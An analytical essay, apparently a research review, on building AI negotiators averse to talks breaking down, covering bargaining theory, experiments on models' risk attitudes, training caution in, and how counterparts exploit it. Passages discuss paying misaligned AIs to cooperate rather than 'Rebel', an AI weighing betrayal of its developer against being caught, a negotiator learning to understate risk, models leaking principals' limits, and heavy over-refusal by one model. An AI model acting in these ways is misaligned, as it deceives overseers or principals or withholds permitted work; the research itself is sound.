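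Suppose a client would pay up to 100 for a job, and the contract makes the supplier bear its cost, which is equally likely to be 0 or 100. A risk-neutral supplier needs at least 50 to take the job, and Nash's solution sets the payment at 75. If the supplier's agent has CARA utility with an α of 0.01, it needs at least 62, and the payment rises to 80. After costs, the cautious supplier earns 30 on average, compared with 25 for the risk-neutral one.

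In *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*, Li, Sun and colleagues separate two effects in such cases. More risk aversion weakens a party's bargaining power, which helps its opponent, but it can also shrink the total value of a risky deal, which hurts the opponent. The second effect can outweigh the first when the deal is very risky, but it largely depends on the cautious party having to carry the risk. If the client in the example is risk-neutral and the contract can be changed, both sides gain from moving the cost risk to the client. The cautious supplier then gets 23.5, less than the 25 a risk-neutral supplier would get.

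Only an agent with concave utility benefits from this exception, because an agent with a penalty or a cap has no reason to demand compensation for a risky contract.

### Models in which caution costs nothing

Volij and Winter replace the usual theory of risk with Menahem Yaari's 1987 theory, in which an agent values every dollar equally and expresses its caution by giving less weight to the chance of a good outcome. When they apply Nash's solution to two risk-averse agents of this kind, each gets half, however cautious it is, because the division involves no gamble and caution in Yaari's theory affects only gambles.

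Yaari's theory protects the negotiator mentioned earlier, which squares its chance of success as Clatterbuck and colleagues' approach suggests, only when refusing an offer carries no risk of breakdown. Caution is unnecessary in that case. Volij and Winter show that when refusals do carry that risk, this agent behaves exactly like one with square-root utility and gets a third against a risk-neutral counterpart.

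The source of the pressure to agree matters in other models too. In *On risk aversion in the Rubinstein bargaining game*, Kohlscheen and O'Connell (2008) find that risk aversion can raise a bargainer's payoff when the parties want to settle because they are impatient. These parties discount the future at a constant rate, so the result doesn't carry over directly to an agent that wants to settle because the talks may collapse.

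Osborne's *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model* studies a war of attrition. Two parties make fixed, incompatible demands, and each decides only when to give in. Delay hurts both, because they can start producing something valuable only after they agree. The parties come from two large groups, such as buyers and sellers, and neither party knows how cautious its particular opponent is.

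In Osborne's equilibrium, the bolder buyers end up worse off when some sellers become more risk-averse. Sellers must be indifferent between giving in at one moment and giving in slightly later, and more cautious sellers will wait only if buyers are more likely to give in soon. Buyers therefore concede earlier on average, and the sellers who are still relatively bold hold out for longer. Nash's solution predicts instead that a more cautious opponent is an advantage, and this result returns if everyone comes from a single group.

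Osborne's model still gives the principal of a cautious agent little reassurance, because in both versions the more risk-averse parties concede earlier. When some sellers become more cautious, buyers concede earlier, and the less cautious sellers are the ones who gain.

*The Effects of Risk Preferences in Mixed-Strategy Equilibria of 2×2 Games* (Engelmann and Steiner, 2006) describes a similar mechanism in games where two players each choose at random between two options, in proportions that leave the other player indifferent between its options. If the payoffs are drawn independently from the same distribution, a player's average material payoff rises with its own risk aversion in more than three-quarters of these games, at least for small amounts of risk aversion.

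An invented bargaining game shows how this can happen. Each side either presses or yields. If both yield, each gets 50. If one presses, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both press, the talks break down and both get nothing. When both sides are risk-neutral, in the mixed-strategy equilibrium each yields 80 per cent of the time and averages 48, and 4 per cent of talks break down. If one agent is instead risk-averse, with square-root utility, pressing becomes less attractive to it. The counterpart then has to yield more often, about 90 per cent of the time, to keep the cautious agent indifferent between pressing and yielding. The cautious agent's average rises to 50, and the breakdown rate falls to about 2 per cent.

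A real counterpart seems unlikely to respond to caution in this way. The game has two other equilibria, in which one side always presses and the other always yields, and a counterpart facing a cautious agent has good reason to aim for the one in which it presses. Engelmann and Steiner cite earlier work by Strobel on games of this type, also known as chicken, which found that a process in which more successful players spread would favour ever greater love of risk. Engelmann and Steiner also contrast their result with bargaining, where they accept that risk aversion weakens a player because failing to agree becomes more threatening.

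The standard result has exceptions, but those most favourable to caution require a risky contract that the cautious side cannot pass on, talks without a risk of breakdown, or a counterpart that responds to caution by backing down. A designer of breakdown-averse negotiators shouldn't rely on any of these conditions.

### What experiments have found

People's bargaining broadly fits the theory, but risk aversion seems to have only a modest effect. In *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1988) ran three experiments to test the prediction that risk aversion is a disadvantage except when a deal might turn out worse than disagreement. The results supported both parts of the prediction. At the stakes they used, however, risk aversion may have had less effect than focal points, which are settlements that stand out, such as an equal split.

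If AI agents are also drawn to round numbers and equal splits, the shares in the table above overstate what a cautious agent would lose against an ordinary counterpart. They would be more accurate for a counterpart that looks for the other side's weakness and doesn't care about fairness.

Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014), in *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, tested what happens when only one side bears the risk. They had 48 students at Maastricht University bargain in pairs over a sum that averaged €20. Each student negotiated ten times, with four minutes to reach a deal each time. If a pair didn't agree, both got nothing. If they did, one received a fixed payment and the other received whatever was left once the actual sum was known. In the safest condition the sum was €20 for certain, and in the riskiest it was either €12 or €28.

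The students with the fixed payment received less than half of the average sum, and their payment fell as the risk to the other side rose. This agrees with the theory that a party can charge for bearing risk. Students received a smaller fixed payment if they were more risk-averse and a larger one if their opponent was. Nash's solution predicts the direction of both effects.

Among the parties exposed to risk, the less risk-averse gained most from it, although theory suggested that the more risk-averse would. Embrey and colleagues think the students may have paid compensation suited to an average opponent because they couldn't see how cautious their actual opponent was. This would have given less cautious opponents more than they needed. Disagreements also rose from 4 per cent without risk to nearly 20 per cent in the riskiest condition, although the theory being tested predicts none. The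 researchers suggest that risk left the two sides with different ideas of a fair split, with one side wanting half of the average and the other wanting extra for its exposure.

If this explanation is right, some breakdowns have little to do with how much risk each side is willing to take. Making one agent more averse to breakdown would still reduce them, because that agent would compromise sooner on what it considers fair. But it would be accepting a smaller share to settle disagreements that better information or an agreed standard might have prevented.

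The most direct evidence about artificial agents comes from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Bargaining under Risk and Asymmetric Information*, a 2020 conference paper by Schmid, Belzner and colleagues. Two agents learned by trial and error to divide a grid of cells. Each claimed cells by moving over them, and its share was the proportion of the grid it had claimed by the end. If either agent moved onto a cell the other had claimed, the bargaining failed and both received −1.

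The agents learned the full range of results each move might bring, not only the average. To make an agent risk-averse, the researchers had it judge each move by the average of its worst outcomes, and they varied what fraction of outcomes counted as the worst. After 120,000 practice rounds, an agent tended to get a smaller share if it was more risk-averse and a larger share if its opponent was.

These agents learned through practice, without being told, to concede when they were the more cautious side. This suggests that the pattern could also emerge when developers train negotiators against each other. However, the experiment is far simpler than a negotiation between language models. The agents couldn't exchange offers or messages, and the −1 amounts to a disagreement penalty that both had from the start. The published results cover shares and do not show how many failed deals the caution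 prevented.

### Share is not the same as expected payoff

A principal cares about an agent's average payoff, which depends on how often the agent gets a deal as well as on its share. If the disagreement payoff is zero, this average is the share multiplied by the probability of a deal. In both Nash's solution and the game of alternating offers, the parties always agree, so a cautious agent gets a smaller share without making a deal any more likely.

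In real talks, some of the loss comes back. Suppose a risk-neutral agent gets half of the gain when it reaches a deal, and a cautious replacement never fails to reach one. The replacement pays for itself only if the risk-neutral agent's breakdown rate is above a certain level:

- 10 per cent for an agent with a penalty of a tenth of the gain, which gets a share of 45;
- 11 per cent for the CARA agent when the gain is $100;
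- 33 per cent for the agent with square-root utility;
- 50 per cent for an agent with a penalty of half the gain;
- 90 per cent for an agent whose 5 per cent cap leaves it with a share of 5.

At a breakdown rate of 4 per cent, which Embrey and colleagues observed, preventing every breakdown would justify a drop in share from 50 to 48 at most. Every design in the list lowers the share further than that. At 20 per cent, which they also observed, the principal could accept a share as low as 40, so preventing every breakdown would make up for the lower share only with the two mildest designs. Even a mild design gains little if it prevents only half the breakdowns. An agent with a share of 45 that cuts the breakdown rate from 20 to 10 per cent averages 40.5, against 40 for the risk-neutral agent.

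The counterpart benefits far more. When an agent accepts a smaller share, the rest goes to the other side, whereas a breakdown destroys the gain for both. If the agent with square-root utility eliminates a 20 per cent breakdown rate, the two principals' combined average rises from 80 to 100. The cautious agent's principal drops from 40 to 33, and the other principal rises from 40 to 67.

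## Can breakdown aversion be trained into a model, and does it hold at high stakes?

The calculations so far assume that an agent has exactly the attitude to risk its designer chose. A developer can't write a utility function into a language model, but can try to train one in. Researchers have trained models to be much more cautious about gambles with stated odds, even at stakes far above those in the training data, though not reliably. These experiments don't test whether a model can work out the odds for itself, as a negotiator must.

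### How current models treat risk

The Forethought paper on risk-averse AI recommends that AI companies start by measuring how risk-averse their models already are. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, did this for a range of models in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. They gave each model a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, and varied the sure amount to find where the model switched. That point is the model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it values as highly as the gamble.

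In one version, the gamble paid either 20 tokens or nothing, and 10 on average. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57. If 7.57 were a counterpart's offer and 20 the model's own demand, its breakdown tolerance would be 50 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for a risk-neutral agent. GPT-5.1 switched at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which counts as risk-neutral because the sure amounts were whole numbers.

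Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models increasingly treat such questions as arithmetic. Older models usually worked out the average correctly too, but they more often let the details of a scenario override it. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro treated nearly every scenario, from medicine to public transport, like a bare gamble with the same numbers. Only a decision about a teachers' pension fund made them clearly more cautious.

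Claude Opus 5 is an exception. It was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios, and when it chose on a person's behalf, it gave up about a fifth of the gamble's average value to avoid the risk. Its switching point also moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or one at a time, which made no difference to the three other leading models in that comparison.

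Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of their main analysis. It refused 69 per cent of the choices it was asked to make for a person. When the choice concerned how much autonomy an AI should have, it refused 89 per cent of the time if the gamble came first and 1 per cent if the sure option came first, so the order of the options seems to matter more than the risk. A negotiator that stopped responding like this could end the talks, whatever its attitude to risk.

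A model that is risk-neutral about small sums may be risk-averse about large ones. The researchers raised the average value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million, keeping its two outcomes 50 per cent below and above the average. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 but gave up about 8 per cent of the average to avoid the gamble at $10 million. The share given up rose from about 5 per cent to 15 per cent for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10 per cent to 24 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Two smaller open models stayed within 4 per cent of risk neutrality throughout.

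These percentages are hard to translate into a breakdown tolerance because none of the gambles could end with nothing. Giving up 15 per cent at $10 million means taking a sure $8.5 million over an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. A CARA agent with an α of about 0.00000013, for example, would be indifferent between the two. With an offer of $4 million and a demand of $6 million, it would tolerate a 25 per cent risk of breakdown, not far below the 33 per cent a risk-neutral agent would tolerate. An agent with constant relative risk aversion, another standard form of concave utility, could also be indifferent between the sure amount and the gamble. But if it ignored its other wealth, it would regard ending with nothing as infinitely bad and tolerate no risk of breakdown.

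Ordinary safety training may be one source of caution. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the risk appetite of 50 models available in January 2025. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. A 10 per cent rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2 to 8 per cent, and the caution persisted when a prompt told the model to be bolder. A developer could therefore make a negotiator more risk-averse by accident. But these models are now roughly two years old or more. The newer models in the Rethink Priorities tests, which have presumably had more safety training, are mostly less cautious about small gambles.

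### Training on small gambles

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether a model that learns caution from small gambles is also cautious about enormous ones. Their benchmark, RiskAverseOOD, is motivated by the proposal to pay misaligned AIs to cooperate. Such an AI might recognize that pretend prizes are fake, so developers may have to train it with real prizes, and they can afford only small ones. The AI's caution would then have to hold when the prize was most of the world's resources.

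The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100. The correct choice in each was the one a CARA agent with an α of 0.01 would make. They then tested the model at astronomical stakes, where it chose between a higher chance of a smaller payment, labelled "Cooperate", and a lower chance of a vastly larger one, labelled "Rebel". In each prompt, they stated the probabilities and told the model to read impossibly large dollar figures as correspondingly large amounts of resources.

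Before training, the model chose Cooperate about 2 per cent of the time. Training it to imitate worked answers raised that rate to around 70 per cent, with or without extra examples in which several options were equally good. Training it on pairs of better and worse answers raised the rate to 52 per cent. Activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, raised it to 39 per cent. Zhang and colleagues report that the caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude.

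Even the best versions took the risky option nearly a third of the time, which the researchers consider too often for a safety measure. That rate would also be too high for brinkmanship, where an agent in a stalemate faces the same choice repeatedly. If an agent wrongly took the risk 30 per cent of the time and its decisions were independent, it would have an 83 per cent chance of doing so at least once in five rounds. A model's errors within a negotiation are probably related, so the true figure could be much lower.

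A commercial negotiator poses an easier problem in one respect, because its developer can train it on simulated deals of any size. The training would probably have to include large deals, because the mild caution that suits them barely shows in small ones. An agent that applied an α of 0.01 to its principal's money would give away nearly all of a $1 million gain. An α of 0.000001 is much milder, but it has almost no effect on gambles of up to $100. An agent with that α values an even chance of winning $100 at about an eighth of a cent less than $50.

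### Caution as a character trait

Dhoot and colleagues trained models on the description of a character instead of on gambles. They wrote constitutions that contained 8 to 13 first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and gave the CARA formula with its default α of 0.01. They then used distillation, with a frozen copy of the model as the teacher and the constitution in its prompt. The student, which was never given the constitution, wrote answers about 960 uncertain situations, including legal settlements and career decisions. Training moved the student towards the answers the teacher would have given.

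None of these situations offered a choice between numerical gambles, so the RiskAverseOOD questions were in an unfamiliar format. The table shows how often each model made the CARA agent's choice, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes. The last two columns are for the constitution that worked best in training.

| Model | Untrained | Constitution in the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
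| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 85% | 54% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 86% | 39% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 87% | 86% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 88% | 91% |

All four models followed the constitution when it was in the prompt, but only Google's Gemma models kept that level of caution without it. Safety researchers want the trait trained into the model because a prompt offers no protection once someone removes it. A company that runs its own negotiator controls the prompt and may not need the training. The constitution also had a much clearer effect than the instructions to haggle hard in Anthropic's office marketplace, perhaps because it contained a formula and the test supplied the numbers.

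The two trained Qwen models did far better when the researchers changed the format, for example by placing the choice within a longer piece of work or making the model act through a software tool. Averaged over four such tests, they made the CARA agent's choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time. This may be because the original test told models to return only the label of their choice, while these tests left room for calculation. One of the four tests replaced the numerical odds with words such as "likely", as a person describing a negotiation might, and all four trained models chose cautiously in at least 95 per cent of those cases.

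The trained Gemma-4-31B had the best score in the table, but it was far too cautious. It turned down all 64 gambles in a test where even a CARA agent would have taken every one. The untrained version and the version with the constitution in its prompt took all 64, so the training caused the fault. When asked how much of a budget to put at risk, the trained model always answered zero, usually without calculating. It seems to have learned to pick whatever looks safe. As a negotiator, it would probably accept the first offer above its floor, and a test that only rewarded caution would not reveal the problem.

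Training also made the models more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later, which the researchers call myopic reward. In Qwen3.8-27B, the rate of such answers rose from 33 per cent to between 68 and 78 per cent, depending on the constitution. This could weaken a negotiator further, because in many bargaining models the more impatient side gets the smaller share. But the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and the researchers did not observe whether the models would wait for a better offer.

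The caution clearly spilled over to a user's money in Gemma-4-12B, but hardly at all in Gemma-4-31B. To make a negotiator averse to breakdown, a developer would have to rewrite the constitution so that the caution covered the principal's gains. The change would be easy to write, but the experiments don't show how well a model would learn it.

### Estimating the risk of breakdown

RiskAverseOOD and the tests that Dhoot and colleagues added contain no negotiations. The risk-averse agents in Schmid and colleagues' grid game did bargain, but they weren't language models.

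A model facing a stated gamble is given the probability of losing, but a negotiator has to infer it from offers, messages, silences and what it knows about the other side's alternatives. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models risky choices with either stated odds or a history of past outcomes. Models trained to reason behaved similarly in both cases, while the choices of conversational models differed considerably. A reasoning model may therefore handle odds learned from past deals about as well as stated ones. But the gambles had no opponent, and a negotiator's counterpart can behave differently from those in its past deals.

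An agent's trained caution may have no effect if it underestimates the risk of breakdown. In the earlier example, with an offer of 40 and a demand of 60, an agent with square-root utility tolerates a breakdown risk of 18 per cent. If it always believes the risk is half its true value, it will hold out for 60 up to a true risk of about 37 per cent, which is more than the 33 per cent a risk-neutral agent with accurate estimates would accept.

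An agent can also exceed its risk cap when its estimates are right on average. Suppose every refusal carries a 10 per cent risk of breakdown, and an agent with a 5 per cent cap estimates the risk at 4 per cent half the time and 16 per cent the other half. It refuses only when its estimate is 4 per cent, so every refusal it makes exceeds the cap.

An agent is slow to correct such errors from experience when the risk is small. After ten refusals that each carried a 5 per cent risk, it has a 60 per cent chance of having seen no breakdown, and could easily conclude that refusing is safe. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below 5 per cent, it would need 59 comparable refusals without a breakdown. A company that buys office supplies can collect that many in a week, but no government has 59 comparable peace negotiations to learn from. A cautious agent also learns less from its own record,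 because it seldom refuses an offer and so seldom sees what follows a refusal.

An agent trained in practice negotiations with a penalty for breakdown needs no explicit estimates, but what it learns depends on how realistically the simulated counterparts walk away. If they are more patient than real ones, the agent will learn to bargain too hard, even with the right penalty.

### A limit outside the model

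The alternative is to leave the model's attitude to risk unchanged and put the limit in ordinary software around it. The model would draft its replies, and a program would check each refusal before sending it. If the refusal would take the total estimated risk above the cap, the program would accept the counterpart's offer instead, provided the offer was above the floor. This limit works the same way at $100 and at $10 million, so it doesn't depend on how well a trained disposition carries over to higher stakes. An auditor can also read the limit directly.

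A middle course would be to state the limit as a hard rule in the prompt. Mikaelson and colleagues found that models chose most consistently when a bad outcome triggered a definite consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. Rewording these questions moved the switching point by 1 to 6 per cent of the gamble's range, compared with 15 to 24 per cent in three cases where the prompt stated no such consequence. A precise limit may therefore hold better than a general request to be careful, but a model can still ignore a prompt, unlike a program with the final say over its messages.

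The program still needs a probability of breakdown. If the negotiating model supplies it and was rewarded for good prices in training, it may learn to understate the risk so that it can keep refusing offers. A separate model, trained on records of past negotiations and scored only on accuracy, would be a better source, but it would have just as little evidence about rare disputes.

A simpler program could follow a rule based on things it can count, such as accepting the best offer above the floor after three refusals or a day before the deadline. This rule requires no risk estimate during the talks, but the designer has to guess in advance how dangerous a refusal is. Three refusals that each carry a 2 per cent risk of breakdown give a total risk of about 6 per cent, while three at 10 per cent each give 27 per cent. A count of refusals also misses other tough behaviour, such as insults and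 ultimatums, that can drive a counterpart away without rejecting any offer. To catch those, the software would need another language model to read the messages and judge how much risk they add.

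## How could a tougher counterpart exploit such an agent?

An agent programmed to accept the best offer above its floor after refusing three times will avoid many breakdowns. But a counterpart that knows this rule has no reason to offer more than barely above the floor, since it can wait for the agent to accept. Other ways to exploit a breakdown-averse agent require less inside knowledge, but the counterpart must commit itself, bluff or threaten harm.

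### Finding out what the agent tolerates

If an agent's design is public, the counterpart can work out the lowest offer it will accept. The illustrative figures below assume that the seller's agent would get the 60 it demands if it refused and the talks survived. The last column shows the probability the agent must assign to an offer of 20 being final before it accepts.

| Design | Lowest offer it accepts at a 10% breakdown risk | Lowest offer it accepts at a 30% risk | Belief needed to accept a "final" 20 |
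|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 54 | 42 | 67% |
| Square-root utility | 49 | 29 | 42% |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | 52 | 38 | 60% |
| Penalty of 100 | 44 | 12 | 25% |
| Cap of 5% | its floor | its floor | 5% |

The cap on breakdown risk is the easiest to exploit. A counterpart that knows the cap only has to push the agent's estimate of the risk above it, say from 4 per cent to 6, perhaps by answering slowly or mentioning another supplier. The agent then accepts any offer above its floor.

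A counterpart that can't see how the agent was designed can learn about it through testing. If the agent is a commercial product, the counterpart can buy a copy and practise on it without risking a real deal. If the agent were perfectly consistent, seven tests would be enough to find the lowest offer it would accept to within one unit out of 100, because each test halves the range. Language models are less consistent, so the search would take longer, but the result would apply to every copy with the same settings.

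Sometimes the agent tells the counterpart its principal's limit or weaknesses. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measures how often this happens and what it costs. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has 1,764 scenarios in which an agent negotiates a refund, a deposit or a sale for someone against a scripted program. If the agent reveals the worst terms its principal would accept, the program offers exactly those terms and doesn't improve on them. If the agent reveals a weakness, such as a deadline or the lack of an alternative, the program concedes at most half of the surplus above the principal's limit.

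A careful rule-based agent won 70 per cent of the surplus available to it, but won none when Liu added one sentence stating its limit. Seventeen language models that anyone can download revealed their limit in 2 to 80 per cent of their negotiations, and 16 of them stated it more often than they broke it. When Liu forced the sentence on two of the smaller models, their deal rates fell by 11 and 18 percentage points, so stating the limit didn't even make agreement more likely. A model that reveals its principal's limit could easily reveal its breakdown tolerance too, although the two are different.

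Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations between nine models and told both sides how patient each agent was. These patience figures accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the split that the experiment's design could explain. Patience is different from breakdown tolerance, but a principal can set either one in an agent's instructions, and in theory both affect how much an agent loses by refusing an offer.

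A counterpart may also learn something from the model's name. When Liang and Xu had models bargain with copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40 per cent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen. The strongest Qwen model kept only 27 per cent when it sold to other companies' models.

### Do counterparts use what they know?

Liu's scripted counterpart is deliberately harsher than today's language models, which Liu says often fail to exploit an opponent's limit even when they know it. Liu bases this on an experiment in *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026). Copies of the same model haggled over groceries such as rice and soap for up to six rounds, with 320 negotiations for each of five models. In some negotiations, one side knew both limits while the other knew only a range for its opponent's.

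Theory predicts that the better-informed side will take most of the gain, but it got only 28 to 42 per cent with every model, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The informed agents tended to mislead their opponents about their own limits, but this didn't help them. According to Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the informed agents conceded towards the ambitious prices their opponents proposed. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) describes a similar gap in negotiations over several issues at once. The agents often inferred early and accurately what their partners wanted, but they didn't reliably benefit from knowing it.

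A designer shouldn't count on this for protection. Liu's program exploits a known limit perfectly using a fixed rule, which a counterpart could write in a few lines of ordinary code. A counterpart could also train a model. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for its profit, while its opponent stayed untrained. When the trained model knew its opponent's limit, the price moved in its favour by 35 to 47 per cent of the total gain. In one version the average price was above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money by agreeing.

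Capability seems to have a similar effect. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covers more than 5,000 games and 30 models, reports that the more capable an agent is, the more it extracts from weaker ones. Play shifts from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current leading models. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) also found that stronger models consistently got more out of weaker ones.

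### Opening with an extreme demand

A counterpart can open with an extreme demand without knowing the agent's tolerance. The uninformed agents in the grocery experiment did well with ambitious prices, and in the earlier calculation the agent with a 5 per cent cap lost nearly all of its share to an extreme opening.

Extreme demands are normally risky because the other side may leave. In Liu's benchmark, a rule-based agent that never conceded drove the counterpart away in 97 per cent of scenarios. A breakdown-averse agent seldom leaves, so its counterpart can open with extreme demands at much less risk.

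*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a demanding style with a conceding one. Groups of three traded coloured chips that each player valued differently, with three proposals per player. The players were 216 people, language models, or Bayesian agents, which are programs that update their estimates of what others will accept and then make the proposal that maximises their own expected gain. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the others often rejected their proposals. They still earned 74 to 80 per cent of the most a group could gain, compared with 54 to 69 per cent for groups of people and groups of GPT-4o agents, and 42 to 45 per cent for groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents. The language models tended to offer many chips for few, and the other players usually accepted.

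A rejected proposal in this game only used up a turn, but a refusal in a real negotiation might end the talks. The researchers also never put different kinds of player in the same group, so the results don't show how much a Bayesian agent would have gained at a language model's expense. Qian and colleagues warn, however, that more demanding counterparts could exploit the models' readiness to concede. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less generous.

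In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell electronics, vehicles and property, each negotiating with all the others. The toughest sellers weren't the most successful. GPT-4o-mini made the most profit per deal but closed few deals, while GPT-3.5 closed many but made little profit on each. GPT-4.1 balanced profit per deal against the number of deals and earned 13 times as much in total as GPT-3.5.

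GPT-3.5 gave buyers average discounts that varied by only 2.6 percentage points across the models it faced. A soft seller may therefore do badly against ordinary counterparts as well as skilled ones. Zhu and colleagues also found that buyers with large budgets settled sooner and got smaller discounts, despite instructions to get the lowest price. These models are old, but an agent with a low breakdown tolerance would have a similar tendency by design.

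### Commitments and stubbornness

Schelling pointed out that a negotiator can gain by giving up its own freedom to concede, provided the other side sees it do so. The counterpart has to bind itself before the agent does. It doesn't need to know the agent's exact tolerance, only that the agent would rather take the final offer than nothing. For instance, a buyer could publish its own agent's code, with a line that rejects any deal giving the buyer less than 80 of the 100.

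If this commitment is certain, even a risk-neutral agent takes the remaining 20. Breakdown aversion matters when the commitment is doubtful. In the table, a risk-neutral agent gives in only if it thinks the commitment is at least 67 per cent likely to be real. The square-root agent gives in at 42 per cent and the capped agent at 5 per cent, so a counterpart facing a cautious agent can often bluff successfully.

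A counterpart that can't bind itself to a position may still imitate one that never yields. The economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul analysed this tactic in 2000. In their theory, a small chance that a bargainer really is stubborn gives ordinary bargainers a reason to pretend to be stubborn too.

In an example that adapts the idea to breakdown risk, the buyer's and seller's agents each demand 60 and offer 40. Each thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the other will never yield, and each hour of stalemate carries a 1 per cent risk of breakdown. A risk-neutral agent will wait only if its opponent seems at least 2 per cent likely to give in during each hour, because a 2 per cent chance of gaining 20 balances a 1 per cent chance of losing 40. A risk-averse agent with square-root utility needs a chance of nearly 4.5 per cent.

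This works against the cautious agent, even though its opponent has to give in more often, as in the chicken game described earlier. An opponent that should give in often but hasn't soon looks truly stubborn. The cautious agent can't build the same reputation as quickly, so in equilibrium it makes up the difference by giving in immediately 92 per cent of the time.

When both sides are risk-neutral, 20 per cent of these talks break down and each side averages 40. When only the seller's agent is cautious, about 1 per cent break down. The seller's average stays near 40, while the counterpart's rises to 58.

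The counterpart can then ask for more. If it demands 80 instead of 60, the cautious agent still gives in immediately about 71 per cent of the time, and the counterpart now averages 68 to the cautious agent's 23. Against a risk-neutral agent that demands 60, a counterpart that asked for more than 60 would be the one under pressure to concede. The tactic works only if some stubborn counterparts exist, or at least seem likely to, and both sides know which of them is more cautious. Simple scripted agents that never concede would make it more believable when a counterpart pretends to be stubborn.

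### Threats and brinkmanship

Some threats are made only because the target is known to give way. Suppose a supplier's agent threatens to stop unrelated deliveries unless the buyer's agent accepts a higher price. Stopping them would also hurt the supplier, so it would have no reason to threaten an agent that ignored threats. The supplier has to be able to stop the deliveries and to expect the buyer's agent to yield. If that expectation is right, the supplier rarely has to carry out the threat and needs little commitment to doing so.

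A disagreement penalty strengthens the counterpart's threat to walk away, because the agent treats a breakdown as worse than it is for the principal. The penalty can also attract people with whom no worthwhile deal is possible. A buyer who would pay at most 850 for the machine can't reach a deal with a seller who won't accept less than 900. But a heavily penalised agent without a price floor would sell to this buyer anyway, so the buyer could profit just by opening talks and threatening to end them.

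*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested brinkmanship in 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, the models announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match it. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to nuclear war.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 signalled restraint and usually kept to it. Its opponents learned that they could safely escalate, and GPT-5.2 lost all four such games against the other two models. When it played a copy of itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, although one slowly lost territory.

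In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 escalated sharply and won six of eight. Claude and Gemini had counted on its restraint shortly before losing to it. A counterpart that exploits an agent's caution therefore takes a risk, because that caution may disappear under conditions the counterpart hasn't seen.

Threats usually failed in Payne's games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions, and no model chose any of the eight options that gave ground, even when losing. A negotiator built to give ground would presumably yield more often, making threats more effective. However, the sample is small, and deadlines and scenarios varied together, so Payne couldn't fully separate their effects. None of the models had a trained or explicit breakdown tolerance.

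### Credible offers and credible threats

Thornley and MacAskill consider a related danger in the Forethought paper. If a developer can steer a risk-averse AI with small payments, an outsider might steer it with larger ones. They reply that such an AI cares more about whether an offer is credible than about its size. Their CARA agent, which chose the likelier $394 over the whole universe, would make the same choice if an outsider were offering the universe. They expect AIs to trust their developers more than outsiders, because a developer can build a record of paying, while an outsider's offer might be a test or a promise that won't be kept.

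Similar reasoning covers some threats. Suppose an outsider threatens to destroy everything an AI owns unless it betrays its developer. If the AI thinks the outsider would strike with 10 per cent probability after a refusal and 2 per cent after a betrayal, betrayal lowers that risk by 8 percentage points. But if the developer would have a 50 per cent chance of catching the AI and taking away everything it owns, betrayal adds far more risk than it removes. The developer will often pose the larger risk, because it can watch the AI closely and already controls its pay. It could also promise to compensate the AI for damage from any threat it reports, although that wouldn't help if the damage couldn't be repaired.

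In ordinary bargaining, the agent has the authority to accept a poor price, so it can give in to a threat without betraying anyone or facing a punishment that would offset the threat. Threats to leave can also be highly credible, especially from a counterpart with another supplier waiting.

An agent that cares mainly about credibility is easy to pressure into conceding. If the CARA agent treats the principal's money as its own, it will take $400 instead of holding out for $600, even when it thinks the counterpart's threat to end the talks is only 2 per cent likely to be real. Thornley and MacAskill's reply works when the developer can make a more credible promise than the outsider, but it doesn't protect a negotiator from a counterpart that can credibly threaten to end the talks.

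The payment formula would make the agent hold out like a risk-neutral one, but only by removing its aversion to breakdown on the principal's behalf.

### Defences and what they cost

A principal can hide the agent's tolerance. It is safest to store it only in the program that checks the agent's refusals, because a language model can't reveal a number it has never seen. Secrecy makes the tolerance harder to audit, though a regulator could inspect it in confidence. A counterpart can also still learn it by watching when the agent concedes.

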